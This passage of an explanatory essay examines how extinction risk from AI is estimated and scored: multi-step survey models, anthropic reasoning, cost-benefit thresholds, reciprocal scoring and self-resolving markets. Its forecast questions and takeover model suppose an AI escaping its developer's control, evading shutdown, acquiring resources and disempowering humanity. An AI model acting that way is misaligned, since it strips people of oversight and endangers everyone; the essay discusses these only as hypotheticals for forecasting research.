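| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than AGI that only looks safe | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets into situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
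| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. When the survey asked respondents directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

But the essay's headline figure, about 1.6%, is the geometric mean of 5,000 results. To get each result, Bates randomly picked one respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%.

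Bates explains that a high answer at one step can't offset a low answer at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the risk is 1.6%. The simulation picks the answer for each step independently, so the ordinary average of its 5,000 results should be close to 18.7%. The 1.6% figure comes from using the geometric mean.

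The ordinary average is the better estimate of the overall risk if one of the results is right and nobody knows which. Bates puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread of results. He argues that we are probably in a low-risk world, but that if we aren't, the risk is much higher than the average.

The estimate also depends on how different people's answers are combined. If one person gives 90% to each of six steps and another gives 30%, their overall estimates are 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. Averaging their answers at each step first gives 60% per step and an overall estimate of only 4.7%. Picking one of their answers at random for each step also gives 4.7% on average. Either of these step-by-step methods is reasonable if the two people's disagreements about the steps are unrelated, but not if one of them is simply more worried about AI in general.

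The choice of steps is a judgement too. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican primary. That made his chance of winning the nomination about 2%, but he won it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal suggests that Silver had treated the stages as too independent. A candidate who does surprisingly well at one stage may have strengths that help him at the next.

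Even a sensible model can produce very different answers if its inputs are uncertain. One commenter on AI as Normal Technology estimated a risk of about 1% by multiplying the probabilities of five steps: 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%. The 20% was the chance that people fail to give powerful AI acceptable goals, and the 15% was the chance that no well-behaved AI stops a hostile one. Raising these to 60% and 50% gives a risk of about 9%. Another commenter objected that many companies will build many AI systems, so even if each system is unlikely to cause a disaster, the chance that at least one does may be much higher.

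A model also can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong. If a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the real risk is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.05%. That is about 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it depends on the forecaster's guess about the model.

### Why the estimates spread so widely

People estimating tiny probabilities have no obvious bounds to keep their guesses within. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania at least knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, but an extinction risk of one in a hundred or one in a trillion would not be obviously absurd. In a survey of AI experts cited by titotal, estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

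More data doesn't always make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. titotal took a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern, and extended that pattern to the death of all humans. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. But the data covered about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation added seven more. If the trend line curved down even slightly, the risk could be a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths would be weak evidence about future systems.

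Trying to be humble can make an estimate worse. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. The first number a respected researcher gives for a new danger can also become the moderate position because others repeat it, whether that number is 5% or 0.1%.

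Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources with estimates for disasters of many kinds. About 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument.

They rated each method on its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, its usefulness for policy and how easily a small research group could apply it. Averaging experts' opinions, the usual method for AI, rated medium for rigour and low for treatment of uncertainty and usefulness. Prediction markets got the same ratings. Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models, rated high on those three criteria, but AI has no comparable model to adapt.

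An estimate from an explicit formula can still depend mostly on judgement. Two teams estimated the risk that research on dangerous flu strains would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise. The 2022 tournament had many of these features, but few participants changed their minds. Better methods can get experts to explain their estimates, but the experts would still lack the same evidence.

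### Whether survival so far is evidence of safety

Humanity's survival so far may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to observe it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that can wipe out observers, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars, because no one is left to record the worst cases. Suppose each generation on some planet has a 20% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and half of eruptions kill everyone. Only 11% of the generations that survive will have had an eruption, so the survivors' records will understate the true 20% rate.

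Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers will find that their own planet has survived for billions of years, even if disasters sterilise most planets every thousand years. To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk from when habitable planets form, instead of from Earth's survival.

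The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas agrees that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but points out that dangerous planets also have far fewer survivors. If 1,000 planets each have a 1% chance of extinction per century and another 1,000 each have a 50% chance, then after ten centuries about 904 of the safer planets still have life, compared with one of the dangerous ones. Everyone alive sees a past without extinction, but nearly all of them live on the safer planets.

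For disasters that kill everyone only some of the time, Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each generation and q the chance that life survives one. The probability of k eruptions in n generations, with life surviving all of them, is proportional to:

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect which value of p fits the record best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be when estimating how often a coin lands heads.

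Thomas also answers the claim that evidence is worthless if we couldn't have seen anything else, arguing that we should consider what all the evidence supports. A fishing net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is usually no evidence about whether a pond has small ones. But if someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would be evidence that there are no small fish.

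His conclusion requires treating our own existence as evidence that disasters are rare. That reasoning is natural in the example with 2,000 planets, but philosophers disagree about whether it applies when we know of only one planet.

The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids, because almost all of humanity's record of survival comes from before AI existed. If we count the four years since ChatGPT as the relevant record and accept Thomas's view, survival rules out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about 53%. It can't rule out a lower risk, or one that grows as AI improves.

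People can also observe disasters that fell short of extinction. If there is a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size hits Earth, there is a 67% chance of no hits in a century. Astronomers could still learn about the danger from near misses.

### The case for giving a number anyway

A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people can't avoid judging how likely a risk is and can only choose whether to state that judgment in numbers or words. A "negligible" risk might mean one in a million to one reader and 2% to another.

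The reply gives an example of how numbers help by making it clear who was surprised by an event. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and raises her estimate of the risk from AI to one in 1,000. The second had given it an 80% chance and only moves to 10.2%.

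They also reveal a mistake in the example. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise her estimate to one in 1,000 should already put the risk at no less than one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure she gave. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if she had only called the risk "negligible".

The reply also supports using numbers because people can follow them over time. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before it began. Meanwhile, news articles gave contradictory answers. But the forecasters could follow new evidence in the news, and they learned within months whether Russia would invade.

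Karger made a similar case to Rodriguez and Harris. Politicians who hold hearings on extinction risk implicitly assume that it is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates give them something to agree or disagree with. He compared this with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because economists, unlike extinction forecasters, can regularly check their forecasts against actual inflation.

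Karger thinks it is hard for policymakers to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what might happen and why. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think forecasters should publish the process and evidence behind their estimates.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A personal probability can be meaningful without being reliable. If a woman says extinction by AI has a 3% chance, we know she considers it less likely than rolling a six and more likely than being dealt four of a kind in poker, and we can work out what precautions she should support. But we can't tell from this whether her estimates of such risks tend to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such estimates.

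### Using a range instead of one figure

A forecaster who can't defend an estimate of 3% may still be able to defend a range. She might say that the evidence rules out neither 0.1% nor 10%, and that she has no good reason to prefer any number in between. A range keeps some of the advantages of numbers, since others can still disagree with its limits, and it shows how little she knows.

One way to build a range is to leave part of the probability unassigned. Beard and colleagues describe a case in which evidence about human adaptability supports a 30% chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% chance of not surviving. The other 60% is assigned to neither outcome, so the chance of extinction lies between 10% and 70%.

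Uncertainty compounds quickly in models with several steps. If each of six steps has a probability between 40% and 80%, their product lies between 0.4% and 26%. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the extremes like this exaggerates the uncertainty, because the six probabilities are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. The extremes become more plausible if the same mistake, such as misjudging how fast AI will improve, affects every step.

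They also recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports separately how likely something is and how confident its authors are in the finding. A 1% risk from a tested asteroid model and a 1% risk from a survey about AI would then be reported with the same probability but very different levels of confidence.

A range of probabilities still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose its ends. Officials don't need the exact figure if an action makes sense at every probability in the range. If it makes sense only at the upper end, they need another rule for deciding. They could plan for the worst case, or they could average the range, which gives them a single number again.

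### What governments should do

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, including limits on releasing models openly for anyone to use and modify. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But they think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, can inform policy.

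Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can know the risk, but also that restrictions would probably increase it. One commenter asked how, given that uncertainty, they could be confident that restrictions would do so, and why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Another thought their essay said too little about the costs of restricting AI, which could be enormous.

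Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it partly settles whether to act before anyone considers the probability. A costly measure whose only benefit is preventing extinction would do no good if the risk were negligible, so their test would reject it even if the true risk were 20%.

The usual alternative is to compare costs and benefits. Suppose a measure costs C, extinction would be a loss of L, and the measure removes a share r of the risk. It is worth the cost if the probability of extinction is higher than:

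C / (r × L)

For simplicity, we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so L is $8,000 trillion, and assume that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The table compares three costs with the 2022 estimates of the median superforecaster (about 0.4%) and the median expert (3%), and with the estimate of the worried group in FRI's later study (25%).

| Cost of the measure | Probability at which it pays | At 0.4% | At 3% | At 25% |
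|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $300 trillion | 37.5% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

All three estimates lead to the same decision on the cheapest measure and the same decision on the most expensive one, even though the highest estimate is more than 60 times the lowest. The disagreement between superforecasters and experts matters only for the $10 trillion measure. Its expected benefit is $3.2 trillion at the superforecasters' 0.4%, which is less than it costs, and $24 trillion at the experts' 3%, which is more. If the risk were 1 in 30 million, the public's estimate when FRI asked for odds, no measure that removes a tenth of it would be worth more than about $27 million.

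The other inputs can matter as much as the probability. If the $10 trillion measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, its benefits exceed its cost only when the probability is above 12.5%, and the experts' estimate is too low to justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, no probability would justify them on these grounds. Valuing each life at $10 million instead would divide every threshold by ten.

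Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any chance of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is a reason to believe in God. But ignoring every small probability would also be a mistake. As one commenter pointed out, nobody would want a critical part in a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

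Officials also need to know what a forecast assumes about their own actions. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and everyone expects a space mission to deflect it. A forecaster could correctly give a low chance of impact, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. Similarly, a forecaster may give AI a 3% chance of causing extinction because she expects governments to regulate it. The formula requires the risk without regulation, which her estimate doesn't provide. It is hard even to say what that risk would be, because companies also work on making AI controllable for commercial reasons.

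When estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, it can be worth paying to find out more. Suppose officials think that 0.4% and 3% are equally likely to be the right estimate. The $10 trillion measure has an expected benefit of $13.6 trillion, for an expected net gain of $3.6 trillion. If officials could learn the correct estimate before deciding, they would adopt the measure only at 3%, and the expected net gain would rise to $7 trillion. The information would be worth up to $3.4 trillion if it arrived while the measure could still work.

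## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will be observed

A government that pays for estimates of extinction risk has no outcome by which to judge them. Peer-based scoring avoids the need for an outcome by paying forecasters for agreeing with each other. The simplest version pays two people whenever their answers match, which gives them no reason to use anything that only one of them knows. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of two players labelling the same picture. One recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because she doubts that the other player knows the species.

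### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a version intended to draw out more of what people know. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two separate groups, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and have no particular bias, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

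In one of their examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they can win by agreeing on 0 just as they can by agreeing on 500 million. But if one of them always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that somebody does, those two can win only by doing it too.

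This argument assumes that everyone who works through a question reaches the same answer. FRI's study of worried and sceptical forecasters showed that this isn't true of AI risk.

Karger and colleagues also offer a more general model, in which a forecaster tries to keep the following sum as small as possible:

a(f − θ)² + b(f − m)² + C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth, m is the average of the other forecasts, C(e) is the burden of her effort, a is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and b is the size of the prize. More effort gives her a more precise clue about θ. Since the other forecasters' clues are also right on average, her own clue is her best guide to both θ and m, and she reports it. A bigger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

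The model leaves out any shared starting point. Suppose everyone starts from a published estimate of 5% for extinction by AI. One forecaster finds evidence that points to 1%, considers it as reliable as the published figure, and settles on 3%. She expects the others' evidence to point to 3% on average, but they will also give half the weight to the published 5%, so she expects their forecasts to average 4%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 4%. If the others reason the same way, her best report rises to 4.5%, and further rounds of this reasoning bring everyone's report back to 5%. This danger is realistic because 5% was the most common estimate in the background material for FRI's 2022 tournament.

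Forecasters might also think the other group is biased, copy an easy answer, or collude with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous, requiring forecasters to contribute to team discussions, and recruiting people who value their reputations. Large teams that share what they find would make it less likely that a forecaster knows something the other team doesn't. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

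These precautions don't make everyone honest. In an anonymous survey after an August 2020 experiment with proven forecasters, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited through Prolific to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly divided them into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In the first group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In the second, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, a random draw decided the winners.

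In the table, lower scores are better, and the unit is one standard deviation of the third group's scores.

| Group | People | Median error score | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Prizes by random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

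The two groups given an incentive were more accurate than the third, and the small difference between those two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which also used people's low and high estimates, the group offered prizes for accuracy did somewhat better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

Lehmann points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because the participants predicted a separate panel rather than each other. The panel also competed for prizes based on how well its forecasts matched what happened on June 30, and a panel forecasting extinction could not be scored that way.

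The participants weren't very good at predicting the superforecasters' answers, either. For new cases in India, the second group's median was about 122,000, close to the first group's 118,000 and far above the superforecasters' 75,000. For earthquakes worldwide, the second group's median was 133, the first group's was 130 and the superforecasters' was 180. Most people in the second group seem to have given their own best guess, which is what the organisers wanted. But they were members of the public answering a survey for a small chance of winning $100. Experienced forecasters with more at stake might think harder about what the other group will say.

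Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty without observing an outcome and found the evidence that they work sparse and weak. Many of the methods are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay, and he doesn't recommend using them in policy yet. He does report an encouraging result for small risks from a 2025 study of unlikely events by Atanasov and others, in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

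### Who predicted the others best in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, Karger and colleagues argued for using reciprocal scoring on existential risk, though they said any gains might be modest and limited to plans one to five years ahead. That year's tournament used peer-based scoring for some prizes, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

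People with common opinions have an advantage in guessing what others think, so the participants who best predict the group's forecasts may not be better judges of the risk. Suppose eight of ten participants put the probability of extinction at 1%, the other two put it at 20%, and everyone assumes that the rest think roughly as they do. The eight will predict the group's forecasts well and the two will predict them badly. If eight had said 20% and two had said 1%, the more worried participants would look like the better judges, although the risk would be the same.

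Skill at predicting people could still be correlated with good judgement in general. But the participants who forecast events most accurately on the tournament's resolved questions did not share the low estimates of those who were best at predicting people.

The relationship between people's skill at predicting others' answers and their own beliefs also varies by subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of experts on digital minds, meaning computers that could have experiences. The experts' skill at predicting colleagues' answers was only weakly related to most of their own beliefs, except that better predictors expected the welfare capacity of digital minds to grow faster. The survey measured this skill with only two questions, and the report warns that it may be a poor guide to the accuracy of a person's own views.

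### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no outcome. It works as follows:

1. The first participant sees a starting forecast and reports her own probability.
2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability, α. If it continues, the next participant sees all the earlier reports, adds what she knows and makes her own report.
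3. When the market stops, the last report becomes the reference, r.
4. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else's pay depends on how much closer her report was to r than the one before it.

The market measures closeness by the negative cross-entropy between a report q and the reference:

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

This is the log score a forecaster would expect if the event had probability r. For a given r, it is highest when q equals r. If the previous report was q₀, the payment is the improvement:

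r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose the forecast stands at 10%, Anna raises it to 20%, and the last participant, Bob, reports 30%. Anna earns 0.3 ln 2 + 0.7 ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.13. She would have earned 0.15 by reporting 30% herself, and would have lost 0.17 by lowering the forecast to 5%.

Unlike an ordinary extinction market, this one could pay someone who expects extinction, because it settles while people are still alive.

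But Anna might be able to mislead Bob. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%. Anna privately sees evidence that lowers her own estimate to 49%, though she could have seen evidence that raised it to 99%. Bob knows almost nothing. If Anna honestly reports 49%, Bob reports about 49%, and her cross-entropy score is −0.693. If she reports 99%, Bob believes her and reports about 99%, and her score improves to −0.055. Lying helps her because agreement on an extreme forecast scores better than agreement on an uncertain one.

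The solution is to put enough other participants between Anna and the person who determines her pay that their independent evidence outweighs her lie. Suppose each person has a clue that is right 70% of the time. By the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues, 45 later participants are enough to guarantee that, whatever Anna reports, she expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of what she really believes. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee requires 461 participants.

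The organiser also needs people whose reports earn more than the flat fee. To have 100 of them on average, she would set the stopping probability, α, at 1/(100 + k), where k is the number of people on the flat fee. If k is 45, α is about 0.7% and the market needs 145 participants on average. If k is 461, the market needs 561. Only 76 Metaculus users had answered lbiii's question about extinction by AI, and few people have private evidence on the subject that is even 55% reliable.

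### What honest reporting depends on

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The organiser can guarantee this exactly only if she knows how much the implications of the participants' possible pieces of evidence differ. Without that knowledge, she can still get an approximate equilibrium, in which lying can raise a person's expected payment by at most a small amount, ε. Someone who finds honesty easier than working out the best lie might not bother to lie for so little.

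The proof requires several assumptions:

- Participants are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this.
- They start with the same beliefs about the event and about how likely each piece of evidence would be if it were going to happen or not.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a person saw from what she reported.
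- Once we know whether the event happens, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is overwhelming.

Ordinary prediction markets need most of these assumptions too, but an outcome eventually corrects their prices. On AI risk, the assumption about starting beliefs is clearly false. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the case of two populations of traders, each with its own shared beliefs, and calls the last trader "extremely powerful". If the last trader is equally likely to be a superforecaster who says 0.38% or an expert who says 3%, and neither group learns from the other, the report with the highest expected payment is the average, 1.69%, which neither group believes.

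Independence is doubtful too. If 45 participants all repeat an argument from the same essay, they add about as much evidence as one participant.

Honest reporting is also only one possible equilibrium. Everyone could repeat the same meaningless number, although everyone after the first participant would then earn nothing because they would not improve on the previous report. The problem is worse if each person is paid according to a report a fixed, even number of places later, because participants could alternate between 0% and 100% and, in theory, earn unlimited amounts. Paying everyone according to the same final report limits the organiser's possible losses.

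### Manipulation

A company that wants AI to look safe might join the market to push the forecast down. In a cruder design that pays everyone according to the closing price, the company could profit from its own distortion, and nobody could reliably make money by correcting it. Random stopping makes this harder. If five of 100 participants are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the last report is about 5%. Manipulators who report earlier can still distort the forecast, because honest participants who come later may take their reports as evidence.

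Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports or placing trusted people at the end. Organisers could also run two separate markets and use each to settle the other, although each market would then combine only half the evidence. These safeguards are weaker on an anonymous site. *Carroll Mechanisms* notes that without verified identities, a market can refer only to the last k trades, not the last k traders, and one person might have made all of those trades.

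Some laboratory evidence suggests that people don't try to exploit such markets. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argued that traders should simply answer the question, because they need something to coordinate on and the question is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. In their experiment, people traded much the same way whether the market settled on an outside event or on something within the market. Lehmann's review also covers a test by Slamka and others in which such markets were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Neither study tested the random-stopping design, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that testing it is the most important next step.

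Even without manipulation, the design works only if later participants know more than earlier ones. If evidence about the danger from AI builds up over many years, forecasters could earn money today by anticipating it. But if an AI gave no sign of danger until it was too late to act, the last report before the disaster would be as reassuring as the first, and the market would have paid people for low forecasts until then.

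### A forecast of opinions reported as a forecast of events

Readers can also misinterpret answers to peer-based questions. LEAP's first survey in 2025 described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI's report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

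A critic of the question gave an example of how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

Her belief of 23% becomes a forecast of 36%. If the panel had only a 10% chance of error in either case, the forecast would still be 28%.

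LEAP asked for the share of panellists and not for the panel's overall verdict, which adds another complication. Suppose 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it otherwise. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is again 36%. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. The same assumptions can be used in reverse. An expert who answered 23% would then believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance:

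(0.23 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.04

Few experts probably did anything like this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the three scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some of the answers are therefore likely to be probabilities and others shares, and nobody can tell which are which.

FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the format, arguing that even if people in 2030 disagree about how fast AI progressed, FRI will be able to count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. Karger added that the format separates an expert's own opinion from their forecast of colleagues' answers. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still accurately predict the rest of the panel's answers. FRI also argued that one question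 out of 18 had little effect on the report's main findings.

The critic accepted much of this but wanted LEAP to also ask for the expert's own probability. FRI couldn't score that answer, but readers would know what the expert believed. Comparing it with the forecast of the panel would show how much she trusted her colleagues.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

The August 2020 experiment by Karger and colleagues shows how a group can agree and still be wrong. They recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate American deaths from COVID-19 with no sudden change in policy and under each of 13 policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together, they estimated that combining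 compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

Later research supported parts of the ranking. A study of European regions, for example, also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

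The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement about policies did not reveal this error. Anyone who correctly predicted 317,000 deaths would have received a smaller bonus than colleagues who made the same mistake as the other team.

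Peer-based scoring can reward people for working hard and reporting honestly, and a self-resolving market can also combine what they know. But neither method can expose a mistake that all the participants share. A participant who raises the forecast in a self-resolving market from 1% to 10% loses about 0.07 if the last participant says 1%, even if 10% was right. She gains only if she can persuade later participants. In the COVID-19 experiment, official death counts revealed the error within 14 months. While humanity survives, no such outcome would expose an underestimate of extinction risk, so forecasters could keep agreeing on it and being paid for it.

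## Nearer events as evidence about extinction risk

Forecasters can watch for events that would change their estimates of extinction risk from AI without waiting to see whether extinction happens. If an AI system evades its developers in 2029, for example, people can observe that and score earlier forecasts of it. But to use the event as evidence about extinction, forecasters must also decide how much it should raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

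### What an early event is worth

Let p be a forecaster's present estimate of extinction and c the chance she gives to an early event. Let p₁ be her estimate of extinction if the event happens, and p₀ her estimate if it doesn't. If she is consistent, the two conditional forecasts average back to the original:

c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀ = p

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% and the chance that an AI will escape its developer's control for a month by 2030 at 20%. She would raise her extinction forecast to 13% if the escape happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't. These forecasts are consistent because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. If she said 13% and 5% instead, the weighted average would be 6.6%, and she should raise her current extinction forecast or change one of the others.

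Her estimate would rise by 8 points if the AI escaped and fall by 2 if it didn't, so the expected change is:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points

The table compares this with two other invented questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Extinction forecast if it happens | If it doesn't | Expected change | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes for a month | 20% | 13% | 3% | 3.2 points | 6.8% |
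| An AI kills a million people | 0.5% | 60% | 4.7% | 0.55 points | 2.9% |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | 50% | 6% | 4% | 1 point | 0.5% |

A million deaths would alarm her far more than an escape, but she expects to learn less from the question about deaths because she thinks they are so unlikely.

The last column uses the log score. With a forecast of 5%, she expects a score of −0.199 on the extinction question. Learning whether an AI escapes would improve that to −0.185 on average, and knowing for certain whether humanity will go extinct would improve it to 0. The escape question therefore offers 6.8% of the greatest possible gain. The examples in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* fit this calculation. In that paper, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

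### Two opposed groups

FRI used this method in its study of 22 forecasters, which ran in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were worried about AI, and most of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

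The participants debated for eight weeks on a forum and in video calls. Together with FRI, they collected about 250 ideas for events that might change their minds. FRI turned the most promising into questions, most of them with a deadline in 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happened. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe their answers implied if the event didn't happen.

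By the end, the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the growing response from governments rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The table shows five of the most informative questions, with each group's median answers.

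| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance | Catastrophe forecast if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Catastrophe forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
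| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Learning whether safety researchers had changed their minds would give the median worried participant 2.4% of the greatest possible gain in information. Learning the same about superforecasters would give the median sceptic 1.15%. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if safety researchers became less worried. These questions show whom the participants trust, but not what evidence would persuade them.

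Some popular topics turned out to be useless as evidence. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

### How far the answers would narrow the gap

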